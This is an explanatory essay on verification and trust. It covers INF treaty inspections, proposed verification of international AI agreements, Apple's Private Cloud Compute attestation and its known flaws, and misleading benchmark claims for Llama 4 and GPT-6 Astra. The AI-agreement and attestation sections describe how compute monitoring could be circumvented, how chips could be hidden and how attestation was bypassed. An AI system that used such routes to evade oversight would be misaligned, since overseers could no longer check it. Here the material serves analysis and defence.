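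The United States said it had given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. It did not publish the underlying intelligence, presumably to protect its sources. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation in December 2018. Their endorsement is some evidence for it, but outsiders cannot tell how much the other governments relied on American intelligence.

In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow for foreign military attachés and journalists. A Russian general said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that no one could tell a missile's range by looking at it parked. Flight-test records would have been more useful, but Russia did not release them. It also refused an American demand that it destroy the missiles under verification, which would have meant admitting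 the violation.

Russia made accusations of its own. The most serious was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the installation lacked the software and equipment to do so. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from the same type of launcher. The Pentagon said the system it tested differed from the one in Romania, but again outsiders had no way to inspect either system.

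### What inspections could not have settled

Even if the inspections had continued after 2001, they might not have resolved the dispute. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. Inspectors could measure the missile's length and look inside its canister, and with much greater access they might have estimated its fuel capacity. They would have needed evidence from flight tests to establish the range, and a short flight would not have shown that the missile could not fly farther. The inspectors at Votkinsk were also at the wrong factory, because a different company, in Yekaterinburg, had designed the 9M729.

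The inspections also could not establish that the original lists were complete. In 1990 it became known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty banned the Soviet Union from having. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before the treaty was signed, so they were not on its list. By then, American teams had inspected Soviet sites in two of those countries.

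Some claims were outside the treaty. Each side could remove and keep a missile's nuclear warhead before destroying the missile, so the destruction of 2,692 missiles does not imply that any warheads were destroyed. Inspectors could also confirm only past conduct, so an inspector in 1991 could not find out whether a Russian government would still want to comply in 2014. An auditor checking a developer's promise about next year's data has the same limitation.

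### Three readings of "trust, but verify"

For the missiles on the lists, the record supports reading Reagan's proverb to mean that checking replaces trust, and that the word "trust" is only there for politeness. Neither government had to believe the other was honest, because its own officers counted the missiles and watched them burn. Demanding this much access made sense because each expected the other to cheat if it could. An American who thought every Soviet official was a liar could still have accepted that 1,846 missiles were gone. But the checks did not cover other claims that mattered. For missiles missing from the lists, and for everything that happened on the ground after May 2001, the governments still had to rely on satellites, spies and some trust.

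Others think checking builds trust. Each successful inspection gave the two sides another reason to expect compliance, and the work brought together officers who had trained to fight each other. In The Moscow Times (2012), one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk said he still had "the greatest respect" for the Russian officers he had worked with, and the paper reported that some inspectors had married Russian interpreters. In a June 2001 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2001), the Russian Foreign Ministry called the treaty's implementation "unprecedented valuable experience" for other agreements.

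This is good evidence that the inspectors came to trust each other, but much weaker evidence that their governments did. The Cold War ended during the same years, for reasons that had little to do with the inspections, so relations might have improved without them. The falling number of permitted inspections doesn't show growing trust either, because the negotiators set the limits in 1987, before inspections began. Later agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe followed the INF example by including inspections. The two sides had evidently gained confidence in inspection as a method, but didn't trust each other enough to do without it. Any trust they built was too weak to settle the dispute over the 9M729.

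A third possibility is that checking presupposes some trust, since someone who suspects everything can dismiss any evidence as staged. The Soviet Union had to let foreign officers live outside a missile plant and expect them to keep to the agreed tasks. The inspectors depended on their hosts for transport and safety. Each side had to believe the other was negotiating to get rid of missiles, or the talks would have been pointless.

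Much of this was reliance but not trust, which Baier defines as reliance on good will. Each side hosted the other's inspectors and could retaliate if its own were mistreated, and the treaty spelled out the inspectors' immunities. Fear of retaliation could have been enough to keep both sides cooperating. The record therefore supports a weaker version of the claim, that verification could work even without good will, as long as each side expected the other to still want the agreement and to accept the results of agreed procedures. By 2019 that expectation was gone. Russia offered a display that the United States considered worthless, and the United States demanded the destruction of missiles that Russia said were legal.

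### What states could verify about AI

Several researchers have proposed international limits on AI development, usually assuming that the parties would not trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and made verification central to it for this reason. Most such proposals focus on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large AI systems, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

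As with the missiles, the parties would first declare what they had. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and describe six ways to get evidence:

- security features built into the chips, including remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software it is running
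- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use, to test whether the declared work accounts for all the activity
- programmes for whistle-blowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think each of these could eventually be strong enough to verify compliance by itself. For now, states could circumvent the technical methods, many of which nobody has built or tested under attack. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how practised they are at lying.

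Inspectors might not need to trust the other side's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would record a timestamped hash, a short code calculated from the data, for everything that passed in or out. If they later asked for an explanation, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. This resembles watching the gate at Votkinsk, except that the inspectors would not have to read the traffic as it passed.

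Even good monitoring of a data centre can leave open whether the AI trained there is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that a ban on dangerous AI as such is currently unworkable, because people understand the dangers too poorly. It proposes instead checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that states might confirm that a developer kept a training run under a computing limit without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer. The INF negotiators also relied on a substitute measure, banning missiles by range rather than by the harm they could do, but they had a better idea of how range related to harm.

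Hidden chips are the equivalent of missing missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think states could track new chips because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Finding existing chips is harder. They cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch had identified facilities holding only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if developers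 learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, the search for hidden facilities will fail before the other controls.

Limits on research would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading AI systems. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 possible measures, including whistle-blower rewards, resident auditors and international search warrants, but says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. AI systems are also easy to copy, so watching a developer delete one would prove much less than watching a missile being destroyed.

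A right to search undeclared sites would help only if states were willing to use it. Scher points out that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. Neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was meant to prevent misunderstandings and did not limit either side's weapons.

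*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced systems before release. Exchanging methods could help each country test its own systems, but it would not let either confirm that the other had run the tests.

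After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, it is unclear which decisions the agreement covers or what counts as human involvement, so an inspector would not know what to check.

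*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how the two countries could turn their aims for AI into concrete claims and check them, but notes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In September, 22 political leaders called on the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

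## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of what a server runs

Remote attestation is one of the methods researchers have proposed for checking compliance with AI treaties. Apple already uses it to protect personal data that people send from their phones. In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service that answers AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop to handle alone. Apple claims that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request, deletes it after sending the answer, and never makes it available to anyone but the user, not even Apple's own staff.

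Customers usually have to take such claims on trust. An AI server must read a request to answer it, unlike a messaging service, which can pass on messages it cannot read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a cloud company may say it does not record requests, but a software update could start recording them by accident, or an engineer could copy some while repairing a server. Outside researchers would generally have no way of knowing.

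The auditor who checked the translation company had a similar difficulty, because the auditor could search only the servers that the company disclosed. With PCC, the customer's phone instead checks each server before sending it any data, and sends nothing if the server fails the check. An undisclosed server would therefore get nothing from the phone, although an approved server could still pass data to it if the approved server's software allowed that.

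### One request, step by step

Suppose a patient asks her phone to summarise six letters from her cardiologist, and the task needs a larger AI model than the phone can run. Much of the work to protect her letters happens before she asks.

Each PCC server contains an Apple chip whose first instructions are fixed during manufacture, so nobody can change them later. Apple calls this code the hardware root of trust. When the server starts, the code checks that Apple has signed the next piece of software before running it. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on. Creating such a signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

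The server also calculates a hash of its software, called a measurement. Changing a single instruction would change the hash. A protected part of the chip, the Secure Enclave, holds secret keys that Apple says nobody can extract. The server uses them to sign a report of the measurement, and this signed report is the remote attestation. Apple has issued a certificate for each server's keys, so the phone can tell a PCC server's report from one made on another computer.

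On its own, the measurement is just a long number. To give it meaning, Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC software in a transparency log, a public record to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove any without detection. Such logs commonly work by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries a, b, c and d, and a hash function h, the summary of the whole log is

h( h( h(a), h(b) ), h( h(c), h(d) ) ).

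Changing any entry changes the summary, so anyone who kept an old summary can catch the operator altering earlier entries. A phone can also quickly confirm that an entry is in the log. To check b, it needs only h(a) and the combined hash of c and d. For a log with a million entries, it would need about 20 hashes.

The phone now asks for available servers and receives a short list. It checks their certificates and compares their measurements with the log. Then it encrypts the patient's request so that only servers that passed can read it. The request travels through a relay that is run by another company and hides the phone's internet address from Apple. It also carries a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the sender.

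One of the servers decrypts the letters, writes the summary, returns it and deletes the data. Anything left in storage becomes unreadable when the server restarts, because the server discards the old encryption keys. Apple also left out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a running server remotely. Its staff can see only the kinds of records that Apple specifies in advance.

The phone can confirm that the server reported a listed release of the software, but it cannot observe what the server does, so someone else has to check whether that release deletes the letters. Apple invites outside researchers to do this. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac that simulates a PCC server. They can also alter the software to see how it responds, and read the source code of some important parts.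 Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious faults they find.

The steps prove different things to different people, and each depends on an assumption.

| Step | What it proves | To whom | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple certifies the server's keys | The server passed Apple's hardware checks | The phone | Apple did the checks and certified only genuine servers |
| The server starts from its root of trust | Only software that Apple signed has started | The phone, through the attestation | The chip has no flaw that lets other software start |
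| The server signs its measurement | Which release it started | The phone | Nobody has stolen the keys or tampered with the server undetected |
| Apple lists the release in the log | Apple has publicly committed itself to that release | Anyone who checks the log | Apple shows everyone the same log |
| The phone refuses unlisted software | No server that failed the check can read the request | The phone's owner | The phone does the check correctly |
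| Researchers inspect the release | Whether it protects data, as far as they can tell | The researchers and anyone who trusts them | They are competent and honest, and the simulation resembles a real server |

Together, these steps let outsiders test Apple's claim that the service keeps data private, which they would normally have to accept or reject on the company's reputation. None of the steps formally proves that claim for the whole service.

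### Listed software can still be faulty

The log shows that Apple has disclosed a release, but it doesn't show that the release is safe. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of listing its measurement, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. The patient's phone could therefore send her letters to a server running software that no outside researcher has seen. The log would still discourage Apple from listing software designed to spy on her, because researchers would eventually be able to examine it, though only after the server had read her letters.

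Published software can also contain flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, records one in PCC's server software that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position in the network. Apple has fixed it. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) describes what appears to be the same flaw. Drinor Selmanaj, who founded a security company, took control of a simulated PCC server and sent data about its requests to his own machine. He did not obtain the text of the requests, and he tested the attack only in Apple's research environment. But the tampered server produced the same attestation as a clean one, so a phone could not have told them apart.

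Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000. His discovery is good evidence that outside inspection can work, since someone with no duty to Apple found a serious flaw using tools Apple had published. It is also evidence that a valid attestation doesn't prove a server is behaving properly. The measurement describes the software the server started with, and a flaw in that software may let an attacker change what the server does afterwards.

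The software that does the checking can have flaws too. Apple uses a component called CloudAttestation to build attestations on the server and validate them on the phone. Letem světem Applem's *Urychleně si nainstalujte iOS 26.6. Na iPhone opravuje nevídané množství bezpečnostních děr* (2026) reports that a phone update in July fixed a fault in CloudAttestation that could have let attackers bypass checks on signed code. The report gives no sign that anyone had used the fault against PCC.

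### What the patient still takes on trust

Most of the trust the patient still needs is in Apple, which certifies the servers, signs their software and writes the phone software that checks them. If Apple secretly certified a key that was not inside a genuine PCC server, a machine with that key could report a measurement from the public log while running other software, and her phone would accept it. Researchers could study every published release without discovering the deception. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls Apple's design exceptional but argues that attestation gives users limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple could also weaken the check by updating the phone's software.

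Apple tries to make such a deception difficult. Several of its teams compare independent records before it certifies a server, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. A false certificate would probably require several people to cooperate or be fooled, and any of them might expose it. The patient therefore still has to trust Apple, but not every employee who looks after a server. PCC protects her much better against a careless engineer, or a thief with an administrator's password, than against a determined effort by Apple's leaders to deceive her.

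She also depends on how the chip was designed and made. The chip's first instructions are a good starting point for the checks because nobody can alter them, but that also means nobody can fix a mistake in them once the chip is made. Apple says it takes detailed images of each server's components, seals the server with a switch that detects tampering, and examines it again at the data centre. These precautions might reveal a swapped part, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake in Apple's own design, since a chip with the mistake would look exactly as Apple expected.

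Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation hardware from several major chip makers. Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access to a PCC server might extract data while the server is processing it, so it tries to stop the attacker from targeting a particular user. The system that distributes requests does not know who sent them, and each phone encrypts its request for only some of the servers.

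A hypothetical example shows how far this helps. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 10,000 servers, and each request is readable by 30 servers picked at random. The chance that at least one of the attacker's servers can read a particular request is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03.

That chance is small for one request, but if the patient sends 100, the chance that the attacker can read at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker could not pick her out in advance and might never receive the request. But a cardiologist's letter probably has her name on it, so hiding her internet address would not keep her anonymous from someone who could read it.

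Hiding the address depends on the relay companies. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names them as Fastly and Cloudflare, and warns that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that person's requests to a compromised server. Relays can also fail without collusion. The article cites a Trail of Bits review of Meta's similar service, Private Processing. The review found a fault in how Meta had set up its relay protocol that could have exposed users' identities.

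Few patients will ever inspect the log or run a simulated server. They rely on unknown researchers whose skill they cannot judge. This is easier to justify than relying on one unknown auditor, because it takes only one capable and honest researcher to publish a fault that the others have missed or concealed. If ten researchers searched independently and each had a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 89%. In practice they use the same tools from Apple, so they might all miss a fault that appears only on a real server. And if few people have looked, a lack of reported faults is only weak evidence that there are none.

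### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025 Google introduced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. At launch, Google's evidence for outsiders relied more heavily on an audit than Apple's did. Google said an external auditor had confirmed that the design met strict privacy and security guidelines. It described this as a first step and planned to add further attestation and transparency so that others could check more for themselves.

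An auditor may be able to examine confidential designs that a company would never publish, and can explain the findings to people who could not understand the software themselves. But an audit can go out of date, as the translation company's could, and anyone who doubted the result would need similar access to repeat the work. Apple's approach lets more people check the software, including each new release, but users have to find out for themselves whether anyone has done so.

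### Apple's service on Google's servers

Apple originally ran PCC only on its own chips in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, it announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says PCC's five requirements remain the same: it must keep no personal data after answering, enforce its guarantees by technical means, give staff no special access, prevent attackers from targeting particular users, and let researchers verify all this.

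The new servers use processors from Intel and Nvidia and a security chip from Google. They rely partly on confidential computing, a set of techniques that keep data encrypted while a server works on it, so the server's administrator cannot read it directly. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considers these techniques a useful extra layer of defence but not secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. Apple says it does not depend on them alone. It also opens the surrounding software to public inspection and keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware that belongs to PCC.

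For parts that could leak personal data if compromised, the attestation starts from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so an attacker would have to defeat both to forge it. If each had a 1% chance of being compromised, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.01%. The risks may well be related, for example if one person has physical access to both chips, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

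The change makes the patient depend on more companies, but Apple no longer makes all the hardware used to verify its software. In that respect, she may not have to rely on Apple's word as much with the version on Google's servers as with the original. Apple still has complete control over the software, and phones accept only releases that Apple has approved.

In June Apple had not finished putting these protections in place. It said it would move gradually towards the complete set during the summer preview of its new phone software, iOS 27. iOS 27 was out by 14 September, when Mendes (2026) described its security fixes in *Here’s every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*, but its release does not establish that the servers have every promised protection. Apple also said it would publish the server software and let researchers use live servers in a special research mode, with further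 details later in the year. Those researchers could test some things that a simulation on a Mac cannot reproduce.

### Accurate answers and future protection

If all these checks worked perfectly, the patient would know that nobody else had read her letters, but the summary could still leave out a change in the dose of her medicine. An attestation identifies the software that produced an answer but doesn't show how accurate that software is. To find out how well it summarises cardiologists' letters, doctors would have to compare its summaries with the originals.

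She also wouldn't know how long Apple will keep protecting her data. Apple could write a new release that kept letters for a month and list it in the log, and phones would accept it like any other listed release. Researchers could discover the change and warn people, but the log would not prevent it. Apple could also move the feature to an ordinary cloud service or stop offering PCC.

Smaller changes can make the original claim harder to interpret. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a revised contents list for Apple's PCC security guide. One entry describes an AI agent that holds conversations and uses tools with "bounded cross-request state", which suggests that some information carries over from one request to the next. In 2024 Apple promised to keep no user data in any form after returning a response. The two statements may be compatible, for example if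 the agent handles a whole conversation as one task and deletes everything at the end. But to check whether Apple had kept its promise, a researcher would first have to know when a request now counts as finished.

The patient's reasons for expecting the protection to last are mostly about Apple's incentives. Apple advertises its products partly on privacy, and customers who learned that it had weakened PCC might buy other phones. On Hardin's account, this could be a good reason to trust Apple, as long as enough customers would notice and care.

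## Benchmark scores that were accurate and still misled

A patient can use remote attestation to check which software summarised her letters. To find out how good an AI system is, people usually look at its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. A score seems ideal as a verifiable claim because it is precise and someone other than the developer often runs the test. But most readers want to know whether the system will write a good letter or repair a faulty program, and an accurate score can mislead them about that.

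### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena runs a public leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, that ranks AI systems by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from contests between pairs. On the usual scale, a system with a lead of d points should win a vote against its opponent with probability

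1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

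The experimental version differed from the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

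Meta's score was real, and Meta had disclosed that the model was "experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta did not explain that the score came from a different model than the free one. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed its rules.

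Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still setting them up. Neither reply explains why the announcement used a different version's score. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was about to leave the company when he made this criticism, but the two LMArena rankings support his claim.

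The lower ranking can mislead too, because 32nd place on LMArena does not establish that Maverick was a poor model for every purpose. According to The Decoder, neighbouring systems often had nearly equal scores, and some older systems ranked above Anthropic models that were in wide use. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from Epoch AI, places the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different systems, so the ranks are not directly comparable.

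### Choosing the best of 27 scores

A developer could also gain from LMArena's system without customising anything. LMArena let developers test unreleased versions of their models under disguised names and published results only for models they went on to release, so a developer with many versions could publish the highest score and drop the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

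Choosing the highest score can exaggerate a system's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer tests 27 versions with the same true rating of 1,300. Each measured rating depends on a limited number of votes, so it carries a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about two thirds of the ratings will be within 10 points of 1,300. Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring more than 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

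1 − 0.84²⁷ ≈ 0.99.

On average, the highest of 27 such errors is about 2.0 standard deviations above zero, so the best version should score about 1,320. The excess grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly:

| Versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Every vote behind the 1,320 is genuine, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same number. But an equally good competitor that tested only one version would expect to score 1,300. A reader who sees only the published result cannot tell that the developer selected it, as with the company that chose which of its claims to have audited.

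Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer exploits that noise by choosing the highest score. However, a single pair of copies does not show how large the advantage usually is.

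The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. The paper's simulations give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table suggests that the estimates differ because LMArena's implies a smaller error in each score. With 50 versions, the expected excess is about 2.25 standard deviations, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. LMArena's estimate therefore fits the same mechanism.

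LMArena also said the excess disappears as new votes arrive. If it still counts the old votes, an excess of 20 points should shrink to about 10 when the number of votes has doubled, and to about 2 when there are ten times as many. If more than 10 models had gone through private tests in parallel, LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The label would warn readers while the excess is largest, which is also when a new model gets the most publicity. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

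If the versions differ in quality, some of the score gained by choosing the top scorer reflects a better model. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. This defence is reasonable when the developer releases the winning version, but it does not help someone who downloads a different one.

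Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The researchers also had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much selection contributed to second place. Selection probably mattered less than the customisation. An error of 20 points could move a model several places, but would be unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places.

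### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

In the Llama 4 case, people applied one model's score to another. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, received two scores on the same benchmark. On the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Readers might expect a typical person to score 100%, because ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games.

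An AI model plays through a harness, software that shows it each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work. OpenAI examined ARC Prize's harness in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest parts. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises long histories instead of cutting them. With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

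Astra's two scores come from a similar difference. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra means preserving hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction. The difference is like letting an accountant keep all her working instead of only short notes.

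The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even at the setting called "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The harness therefore accounts for almost all of the gap.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table compared this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra's harness changed two settings to match real-world performance better, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark, but it did not mention the 62.7% there.

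According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8%. An eightfold improvement is still remarkable, but the table made it look closer to thirteenfold. The comparison with Opus 5 may be even less informative. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. If that vendor-reported figure is right, Astra's apparent 70-point lead comes mostly from the harness.

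Neither harness is right for every purpose. OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning and sells them with that feature, so a customer who will use Astra that way has good reason to look at the 99.9%. The Standard harness treats models alike, but identical conditions can handicap a model designed for different ones. But a score can also owe a good deal to the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. The Decoder reports a test in which an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Keeping a model's reasoning is a much more general aid than a harness built for one game.

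ARC Prize accepted that Astra had made "meaningful progress towards generalization". With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize declined to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Many real tasks lack the fixed rules and definite goals of the games. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

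### From a score to a conclusion

A benchmark score usually appears without the written argument that an assurance case would contain, so readers supply their own. Four questions can show where that argument is likely to fail.

| Question | Maverick on LMArena | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which system took the test? | A customised version that people could not download | Astra, combined with one of two harnesses |
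| What were the conditions? | Visitors chose between two answers, and may have favoured length and formatting | One harness kept the model's hidden reasoning and the other did not |
| Who chose what to publish? | Meta chose which version's score to announce | ARC Prize published both scores, and OpenAI announced the higher one |
| Does the test resemble the intended use? | For casual conversation, perhaps, but much less for checking a contract | Only partly, since most work does not consist of games with fixed rules |

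Selective publication can be a problem even when a benchmark's organisers are independent. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but its policy forbids withholding or delaying a result at a sponsor's request. A developer therefore can't suppress a bad score, but it can still advertise only a good one. OpenAI's table gave each model's best score at any reasoning setting. Astra's six scores with the Provider Adapter averaged 98.3%, so its best score was less than two points above the average. Choosing the best score could matter more where scores vary widely.

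It is harder to establish that a test resembles the intended use, partly because developers can train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests similar to those on the leaderboard. Increasing the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI system judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The result is still evidence that a developer can raise a score considerably without making the system much better at other work.

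More careful wording would fix most of these problems. Meta could have written: "An unreleased version of Maverick, customised for conversation, scored 1417 on LMArena. We chose it after testing 27 versions. LMArena has not yet ranked the version you can download." The count of 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, and only Meta knows how it chose the version. OpenAI could have written: "Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning, the best of six runs at different settings. With the harness used for the other models in this table, it scored 62.7%."

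These versions are less impressive than the originals, so developers may not adopt them unless benchmark organisers or customers insist. ARC Prize now labels the harness beside each score on its leaderboard.

Rewording a claim about a test score cannot make the test resemble the intended use. OpenAI could add that ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, but a clinic would still not know how well Astra summarises cardiologists' letters. The clinic would learn more by drawing 200 old letters at random, summarising them with the version and settings it planned to use, and asking doctors to check the results. If all 200 summaries were correct, the formula for randomly chosen claims would give a probability of 201/202, or about 99.5%, that the next one would be correct. The estimate would apply only to similar letters, and only until the supplier changed the system.

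## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

A clinic can test an AI system before using it, but has to rely on promises about how the system's developer will behave in two years' time. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop building more powerful ones if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a narrower one.

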